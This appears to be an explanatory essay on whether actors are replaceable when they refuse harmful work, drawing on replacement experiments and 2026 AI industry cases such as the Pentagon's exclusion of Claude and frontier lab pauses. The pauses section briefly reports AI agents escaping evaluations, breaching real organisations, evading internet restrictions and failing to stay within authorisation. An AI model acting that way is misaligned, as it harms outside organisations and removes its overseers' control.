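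Participants in all three markets judged cancelling a donation for €1 about equally harshly, rating it on average as somewhat socially inappropriate or worse. So the traders in the unlimited market were doing something they themselves thought people should not do.

Of the traders with above-average scruples, 72% tried to make even the least profitable trades. This suggests that the total didn't come only from a few unscrupulous traders, who could in principle have produced it by making most of the trades themselves. When the researchers formed markets only of people with typical scruples, and told them so, the traders still made 99.8% of the possible trades.

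The comparison of the three markets is only indirect evidence that beliefs about replacement caused the difference, so Ziegler and colleagues ran further versions to measure and change those beliefs. Before certain trades, they asked participants how many other people would try to make the next one, and paid for correct answers. People who expected more competition were more likely to trade. The researchers then showed some traders figures from an earlier session in which many people had been active, and showed others figures from a session in which nobody had. The second group expected about 3.7 fewer active traders. Among traders who had to make the first offers, those in the second group were also 26 percentage points less likely to trade than those in the first.

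This is the best evidence that the belief itself changes behaviour. It is less clear how people reasoned. In an unpaid question, traders also estimated the chance that the next trade depended on them, but these estimates did not match their predictions about the others or show the same link with trading.

The study had 1,022 participants. Spare capacity makes replacement easier, and the results suggest that it also gives each firm a reason not to stop. Limiting how much each trader could do removed that reason, even though the traders were no more scrupulous.

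### Social norms and ready-made excuses

A strong social norm might stop people from using the excuse that someone else will do it. In the working paper version of *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2017) concluded from participants' behaviour that people do not use the excuse when a norm classifies the selfish action as immoral. Without such a norm, participants were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could otherwise do so. Their published article (2023) more cautiously describes the data as consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse.

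The traders in the unlimited market recognised a norm and still broke it, so a norm is not always enough. Theirs may have been too weak, since many people would find it easier to cancel a donation than to harm someone directly. The two studies also used different tasks, so we cannot tell from them how strong a norm would have to be.

An excuse can also affect people when nobody could replace them. In *Excuse My Behavior*, a preliminary draft, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) surveyed 2,369 people representative of the German population. Participants chose between a flight from Munich to Paris for €85 and a train for €110, and made similar choices about T-shirts and apples. The purchases were hypothetical, but for a randomly selected fifth of participants, one choice had real consequences. If it was the travel choice, those who had chosen the flight received the €25 difference, while choosing the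 train led to a donation that cut carbon emissions by the amount the train would have saved.

Some participants read that the flight would take place anyway and that someone else might take it if they did not. This raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points. An equivalent statement about T-shirts had a similar but less certain effect, and one about apples had no clear effect. Telling people instead that their seat might stay empty had a larger effect, 12.1 points for the flight.

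No other participant could take the €25 or cancel the donation, so the statement about replacement had no bearing on the effects of participants' choices, but it still made some of them more selfish. A company that tells its staff a competitor would do the same work may therefore make them more willing to do it, whether or not the competitor exists.

### Are others as willing as people think?

People behave worse when others really can replace them, but this does not mean that they are wrong about the others. The evidence on that point is mixed. In the German survey, participants greatly overestimated how many people would make the cheaper, more polluting choice:

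| Choice | Average guess | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Flight instead of train | 53% | 35% |
| Ordinary T-shirt instead of organic | 53% | 42% |
| Apples from New Zealand instead of Germany | 48% | 25% |

People who read the statement about replacement guessed even higher for the flight, by 3.7 points. So did those who read about the empty seat, by 6 points, although that statement implied that others would *not* take the flight. Danzer and Holzmann suggest that people may have adjusted their beliefs to make a selfish choice seem more acceptable. Participants guessed after making their own choices, which would have made this easier.

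Falk and colleagues found an error in the opposite direction. People in the groups of eight overestimated the chance that all seven others would do the right thing, so they believed they were less replaceable than they were. In the version where people decided in turn, those who went first put the chance that everyone after them would give at 31% on average. Of the 17 who gave, only two saw the donation survive. People were much more accurate when they guessed how many others would keep the money, so part of the error probably arose because it is hard to estimate the chance that seven people all do the same thing.

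The traders studied by Ziegler and colleagues were about right that many others would trade. But after the markets with several trades each, they underestimated how much a typical participant, deciding alone, cared about the donations. They had watched people trade eagerly and did not allow enough for the chance that those people had the same reason for trading as they did.

This mistake could matter outside the laboratory. An engineer at a weapons company may correctly predict that her colleagues would stay if she resigned, and conclude that they don't mind the work. If many of them stay only because they expect everyone else to, she underestimates how many would join a coordinated withdrawal, and they may be making the same mistake about her.

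### How much weight an insider's word deserves

These experiments are a poor guide to how often people in contested industries act on the excuse. Participants usually had at most about €10 at stake, and sometimes only a few cents. Most were students, though the German survey was the main exception. A real salary is a much greater temptation, but people may also resist harder when the harm is much worse, so the effect could be larger or smaller. The rules in the group and market experiments also made replacement immediate and identical, whereas real employers and customers may face long delays, higher costs and poorer substitutes.

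The results give a reason for caution when someone who profits from an activity says that others would do it anyway. The belief makes it easier to continue, and the person may have picked it up from colleagues who find it equally useful. But a convenient belief can still be correct. Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief, who went to prison for helping to hide its losses, said that the company would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this did not excuse him. He had an obvious motive for believing this, but he was probably right that he would have been replaced, because large companies rarely leave such a post empty.

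The experiments also do not show that people with something to gain always make biased predictions. Falk and colleagues asked 87 uninvolved people to predict the outcome of the charity experiment, and Ziegler and colleagues asked 41 spectators to do the same for their unlimited market. In both cases, the spectators' predictions were close to the participants'.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an executive would say "our rivals would do it" 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because she has a motive to say it. Someone who thought the claim had a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 60% after hearing her. If the speaker had nothing to gain, and would say it 90% of the time when it was true but only 10% of the time when it was false, the listener should raise the estimate to 90%. The executive's motive makes her statement weaker evidence that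 rivals would take over, but it isn't evidence that they wouldn't.

An insider can make the claim that "someone else will do it" easier to check by naming the rivals and stating their spare capacity and how soon they could start. It also helps to ask whether those rivals would continue if they expected everyone else to stop, since an insider who has only seen them compete may not know.

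## What happened when AI companies refused work or held back?

At a meeting in February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, that his department had many other vendors to choose from. He wanted Anthropic to accept new contract terms and said the other vendors had never raised its objections. He also warned that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have declared Anthropic essential to national security and compelled it to supply Claude on his terms. That threat implied that Claude was hard to replace, although his remark about other vendors had implied the opposite. Over the next seven months the department tried to replace Claude.

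### The Pentagon expels Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of Anthropic's lawsuits over the dispute, describes how it began. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

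Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected to two uses of Claude. He argued that it could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that both categories had many grey areas and that it could not argue over individual cases with a private company, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Amodei publicly refused the day before.

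On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Agencies that depended on them, such as the Pentagon, had six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, and that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon (The Intercept, 2026).

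Even then, the two sides kept talking. The district court found that Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and that the next day Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here". They did not reach a deal. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

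Anthropic wanted to continue its military work on the existing terms, but the Pentagon expelled it for refusing new ones. In one respect, the case is a better test of replacement than most, because Anthropic was not leaving a business that was already shrinking. But it is a poor guide to a voluntary exit, because the Pentagon chose the timing, could keep using Claude during the change, and had Amodei's repeated offers to help with the handover. A company that stopped work overnight would probably cause more disruption.

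### How quickly rivals took over

Some agencies dropped Claude almost at once, but that did not mean they had replaced it. The federal personnel office blocked it on 27 February, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March the health department was still telling employees to identify possible alternatives.

An investor in defence companies, quoted by Capital Brief, said within days of the announcement that military contractors were already replacing Claude with another service. Outside defence, one company that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

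Claude was harder to replace in the Pentagon's own operations. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's order, and American forces were using Claude in the war. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

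By September officials described the move as nearly complete. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that "about 90%" had moved. He said all work on Maven, the data platform Palantir runs for the military, had moved "months ago". On 5 October a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

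The BBC's sources contradict Michael about Maven. In its report, which MyJoyOnline republished, several people familiar with the matter said Claude was still in use a week before the announcement, for intelligence work and for operations against Iran. Multiple sources, including former defence officials and contractors who specialise in AI, said it was embedded in Maven.

Both accounts could be true if another model had become the standard choice in Maven while some analysts could still select Claude. Neither is backed by records that would settle the matter. Michael had led the negotiations and had a reason to make the change sound easy. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, and some may have known only part of the system. The Pentagon missed its own late-August deadline by more than a month, which fits the BBC's account better. Moving Maven took no more than about four and a half months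 if Michael is right, and about seven if the BBC's sources are.

Either way, the Pentagon replaced Anthropic. If the Pentagon's October statement is accurate, all of Claude's work there had passed to others or become unnecessary within about seven months. The BBC reports that the department signed contracts with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the dispute and that some military departments were using OpenAI's tools more widely. Not all of this new business counts as replacement, because the Pentagon would probably have bought from more companies anyway. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

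### What the change cost

None of these accounts includes the financial cost of the change, so the evidence is limited to its effects on time and quality. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems were "not just plug and play". Switching AI vendors poses problems similar to switching arms suppliers, but a new model does not need new hangars or years of pilot training, which helps explain why the Pentagon could switch within a year.

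Opinions of the replacements differ. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that xAI's Grok was far faster than both. A former senior defence official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving from Anthropic to OpenAI and other tools. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, which did not let users build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) or connect the model to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

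The government also kept some interest in Anthropic's models while it was supposed to be giving them up. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber skills, and news outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. Sources told the BBC that Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials point to this continued interest as a sign of the harm that excluding Anthropic could do. The Pentagon may have found adequate substitutes for most of Claude's work but not for its most specialised work.

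The financial effect on Anthropic is unclear. It told the district court that the full measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50% to 100%, and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. But an appeals court, in an order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), noted some evidence that the refusal had helped the company financially. Amodei had told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that Claude's app was second in the App Store.

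The lawsuits have not forced the Pentagon to take Claude back. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so two courts heard the dispute, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The California court suspended the government's measures in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

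On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

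### Has anyone supplied the two refused uses?

The Pentagon replaced Claude in work that Anthropic had been willing to do, such as analysing intelligence. Rivals could take over all of that work without their models being used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Whether any were used for those purposes depends on what the new vendors allow and what the Pentagon does with their models.

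OpenAI says it does not allow either. In a statement published after the deal, OpenAI (2026) listed mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons among its "red lines", and claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. The published terms are harder to compare than this suggests:

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | A usage policy lists prohibited uses | The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to law and to safety and oversight rules |
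| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited outright | Ruled out, according to OpenAI, by the contract, existing law and its own safeguards |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare prohibited outright | Ruled out, according to OpenAI, by the same means and by running models only in the cloud |
| Ability to check | None, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model | OpenAI runs automated checks and keeps its own staff involved |

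OpenAI accepted the general rule that Anthropic had refused. Its contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban autonomous weapons, so the clause prohibits less than Anthropic's did. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would not loosen the agreement.

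Surveillance drew more criticism. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented it "misleading at best". Much of the argument was about analysis that the law already permits. For example, American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers, and AI could combine them on a scale that was previously impractical. Within days of the announcement, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a sentence saying that the system would not intentionally be used for domestic surveillance of Americans. This brought the wording closer to Anthropic's, although people can disagree about what "intentionally" covers.

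OpenAI's arrangement may still make violations easier to detect than Anthropic's did. Anthropic handed over its model and could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed its ban, whereas OpenAI says it can detect violations because it runs the system itself. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, and The Intercept warned readers not to expect proof that they work. Outsiders cannot test either company's claims about classified systems.

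Less is public about the other vendors. In January Hegseth had instructed his department to include "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. If officials did so, Google and xAI accepted the wording that Anthropic refused. Other companies therefore probably gave the Pentagon at least part of the legal freedom it wanted.

None of these accounts reports that the Pentagon has used a rival's model for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous killing, and permission to do so is not evidence that it has. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in doing either. If that is true, the refusal changed who supplied ordinary military AI but did not affect these two uses, which the Pentagon was not going to request. Otherwise, the replacement rate for those uses depends on safeguards whose strength is not publicly known.

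The refusal may also have affected what rivals demanded. OpenAI said it asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and that Anthropic should not be designated a risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI might have asked for weaker limits if the dispute had not been in the news. But the punishment could discourage others from refusing. The 17 former officials warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation.

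### Google leaves Project Maven

The platform that Claude had to leave in 2026 grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with machine learning. Google was one of the project's contractors. After the work became public in March 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A week later, the company published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

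After Google left Project Maven, other companies took over the work. Business Insider reported in December 2019 that Palantir had picked it up, and Forbes reported in 2021 that Amazon and Microsoft had won Maven contracts worth $50 million. The Pentagon had about nine months' notice of Google's departure and several capable suppliers. Maven kept growing, and in 2024 the Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the platform now called the Maven Smart System.

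Maven's growth suggests full replacement but doesn't prove it. Maven might have improved faster or spread through the armed forces earlier if Google had stayed, and there is no comparable project that kept Google as a contractor to test this against. A delay of some months in 2019 could also have become undetectable by 2024. The employees certainly did not stop the military from using AI to analyse drone footage.

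Pressure from staff did change what Google itself did for several years. But Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and it was among the companies that signed contracts with the Pentagon during the dispute with Anthropic. Within eight years, it had become one of the companies that replaced a departing supplier. Staff who press an employer to refuse military work may win a promise that managers can drop when they choose.

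### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, three technology companies announced limits on facial recognition within four days of each other. IBM said on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon announced a one-year halt to police use of its system, Rekognition, on 10 June, and later extended the halt indefinitely. Microsoft said on 11 June that it did not sell the technology to American police departments and would not do so until a national law governed its use.

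The three companies' simultaneous halts had little effect because they were not the police's main suppliers. Police mostly bought facial recognition from specialists such as NEC, Idemia, Cognitec and DataWorks Plus, or searched billions of photographs that Clearview AI had copied from the internet. None of these suppliers joined the halt. A department that lost access to Rekognition could turn to any of them, and most departments had not been using the halted products.

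A replacement rate is meaningless for Microsoft's announcement because the company was not selling to the police when it promised not to start, so rivals had no sales to replace. The promise could still have kept Microsoft, a strong competitor, out of the market, but measuring that effect would require knowing how many systems it would otherwise have sold.

A better-known supplier might also have attracted more scrutiny. Researchers had publicly tested the IBM, Microsoft and Amazon systems and found higher error rates for darker-skinned women, which put pressure on the companies to improve their systems. Clearview was almost unknown until The New York Times described it in January 2020. If police moved from Amazon to a company that journalists and researchers knew less about, their new system may have faced less scrutiny. Data on individual departments' purchases are too limited to show how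 often this happened.

The companies' limits were also narrow. Amazon's halt covered police use of one product, with exceptions such as finding missing children. IBM stopped selling its general-purpose product but later worked on a biometric system for the British Home Office that included facial matching. City bans, such as San Francisco's in 2019, went further in one respect, because they barred local police from using facial recognition from any supplier, so the police had no reason to look for another seller.

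### A rival matches Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also held back one of its own products, Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws could help attackers. It gave selected companies and other organisations access for defensive cybersecurity work through Project Glasswing, and later extended access to government partners. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to repair important software before similar models became widely available.

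That head start was short on at least one test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Later that month, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference in success rates could easily be due to chance.

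OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Mythos Preview on this test less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers, so many more people could use it. To prevent malicious cyber use, OpenAI relied more on filtering requests than on choosing customers.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April, only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, so it must have done nearly all the training beforehand. It would almost certainly have released the model even if Anthropic had put Mythos on general sale. The case shows how soon another company could offer what Anthropic was declining to sell, but not that anyone did more because Anthropic held back.

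A match on one simulation is also limited evidence that rivals had caught up. The simulated network had no human defenders, and two models that score alike on it can differ in how well they find unknown flaws in real software. Anthropic was also still improving its model. The institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, that no model had completed before. By these results, the rivals were about level with Anthropic in April, but Anthropic was ahead again in May.

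### The pauses of August and September

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded in part by pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). This training, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, was meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. *Path to Astra* (September 2026), published by OpenAI, says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

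On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

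Neither company stopped releasing models for long. 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (September 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model on 1 September, the day after it described its pause. OpenAI began offering its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

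OpenAI then announced another, wider pause. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer. OpenAI gave no date for restarting and said only that it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

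OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Rivals kept launching models throughout these weeks. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, during OpenAI's first slowdown (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, August 2026). Elon Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 two days later (9to5Mac, August 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). Google limited access to Gemini 4 Argon at first.

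Some rivals also slowed down. Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. People can cite the launches to argue that rivals fill the gap, or Meta and Anthropic to argue that one pause encourages another.

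The dates don't show whether OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra led a rival to do more. Google announced its model two days after the first reports of that decision, too soon to have trained it in response. A rival that did respond to a pause, by buying more computing power or starting a larger training run, would probably have few results for months.

The pauses were also not independent of each other. Anthropic and OpenAI had both discovered that their agents could break into real organisations, so each had reason to slow down whatever the other did. There was no comparison group, since every leading developer knew about the same incidents and faced the same public pressure. The companies also stopped different kinds of work, so even the number of weeks each lost is unclear. A researcher would need the rivals' training and release schedules from before the pause to tell whether one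 company's pause changed another's plans, and those schedules are trade secrets.

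## Is a frontier AI lab replaceable?

Several frontier labs have written a version of "someone else will do it" into their safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise in February. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could end up "less safe", because the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved and more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

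Other labs have said similar things. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, has suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework says the lab's adoption of some safeguards may depend on whether others adopt them too. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change.

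Anthropic's argument predicts that rivals would replace the models it stopped building, but that nobody would replace its safety work. If both predictions are right, its withdrawal would increase the harm, as George's refusal does when a more zealous chemist takes his post. But these are still predictions, since Anthropic's policy acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also needs a reason to think that others would replace its models so much more readily than its safety work.

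Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could do the work of a top research team or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors have strong safeguards and it needs time to match them. Anthropic therefore promises to hold back when nobody could quickly replace it, or when any competitor that could has strong safeguards. The July 2026 version of the policy keeps the argument against pausing alone, but adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

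Critics reply that each lab speeds up the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) induces others to race as well. Some critics thought the company had promised not to push the frontier forward. A commenter on Holden Karnofsky's essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes questioning Anthropic's employees about what he had understood as such a promise.

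Amodei accepts part of the criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leading company's withdrawal might slow its rivals, and the replacement rate could be well below 100%.

### How far behind are the rivals?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into one index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leading model held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

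The lead has kept changing. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 moved ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, scoring 161 to its 160, according to the Pakistani news site ProPakistani. By September, OpenAI led again, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 167 on Epoch's index.

If a model stays on top for seven weeks, the runner-up may be more or less than seven weeks behind. Suppose lab A releases a model in January and a better one in February, and lab B matches the January model in June. A's first model was on top for only a month, but B took five months to match it. Conversely, if B is always a week behind A but neither releases anything new for a year, A's model stays on top for a year.

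In Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering), the lead also sometimes passes between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini and o3-pro overtook o3. These changes don't show whether another company could replace OpenAI. Other changes may be measurement error. Epoch gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took the lead from o1, a score of about 145 (margin 143 to 147) and o1 about 143 (141 to 144), so the true order could be the reverse.

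The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so Fable 5's one-point lead in June equalled less than four weeks of progress. OpenAI's model was the older of the two, so Anthropic had just caught up.

The index can also miss models that a company keeps to itself. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched an early version of Mythos on one simulated cyberattack. If Anthropic's model could already do this in February, OpenAI was about two months behind on that test, or less if GPT-5.5 was ready before its launch.

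The lag is longer for developers outside the leading American companies. Epoch AI has estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. Its comparison of American and Chinese models found that the Chinese ones have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Amodei says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the gap between American companies seldom exceeds a few months, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

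### Would the followers keep up without a leader?

A short lag shows that rivals can follow a leader quickly, but they may be quick because they can learn from the leader. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, using an American design. A follower in AI can learn from a leader in at least four ways.

A lab that trails the leader can read what the leader publishes. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. A trailing lab can also train its model on a better model's answers, which developers call distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Former employees also bring unpublished knowledge, and Anthropic's founders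 came from OpenAI.

A leading lab also shows others what can be done. OpenAI presented its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained them. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. DeepSeek was already working on similar methods, so OpenAI's success may only have confirmed that the idea was worth more computing power. But a company choosing among ten expensive ideas saves a lot of money and time if a rival shows which one works.

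When the First World War cut scientists off from leading research abroad, their own output fell. If a leading AI lab closed, its rivals would likewise lose access to its future papers, model outputs and demonstrations, but would keep what they had already learned. They would lose less if the lab published little.

A company that only copies the leader can come close to it but can't overtake it, so changes of leader help show which labs depend on others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all led Epoch's index, so each can do some things first, and any one could probably carry on without the others, though more slowly. No Chinese model has led the index since 2023. A shortage of advanced chips may be the main reason, but we would also expect this record if much of Chinese developers' progress came from following American labs. The evidence that they could replace the American labs is therefore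 weaker than their average lag of seven months suggests.

### What a closing lab would release

A lab that closed would free resources that its rivals want, most obviously computing power. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in October 2025 it announced a deal for up to a million of Google's own AI chips. If Anthropic closed, these companies could rent that capacity to someone else or use it to build their own models.

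If a frontier lab closed, rivals would quickly take over its data centres, because the scarcity of chips and electricity makes it hard to expand by building new ones. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with enough power. The closed lab's computing power would therefore stay in use, much as a polluting plant keeps running when it changes owners. Over several years, replacement would be less complete, since companies would build fewer new data centres if one of the largest customers had gone.

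However, much of the freed capacity would go to serving customers rather than to research. Labs use a large part of their chips to answer customers' requests. If Anthropic's customers moved to OpenAI, OpenAI would need many of Anthropic's chips to serve them. The customers would also bring revenue that rivals could spend on research, but only once they could find chips to buy.

Customers would not take long to switch to another lab. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, even though it had to deal with secret networks and a war. A company that uses Claude to write software can try a rival's model the same day, although it may need to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests.

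Staff could move just as quickly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the company's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to accept. The board reinstated him within days, so the move never happened. These employees wanted to keep building AI together, whereas a lab that closed for moral reasons might have more staff who would rather leave the field. But most would still need a job, and rivals would offer them a lot of money.

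Skilled people are harder to replace than chips. Meta had plenty of computing power when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model disappointed many developers, and Meta spent that summer hiring researchers from rival labs to start again. If Anthropic's researchers scattered across five companies, each company would gain good people but not the whole team.

Investors could redirect their money more easily. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on 19 November, WPXI reports. If it had never offered those shares, some buyers would have put the money into other AI companies, and others would have bought something unrelated. Investors might become more cautious about the whole industry if a leading lab closed because it considered its own product too dangerous.

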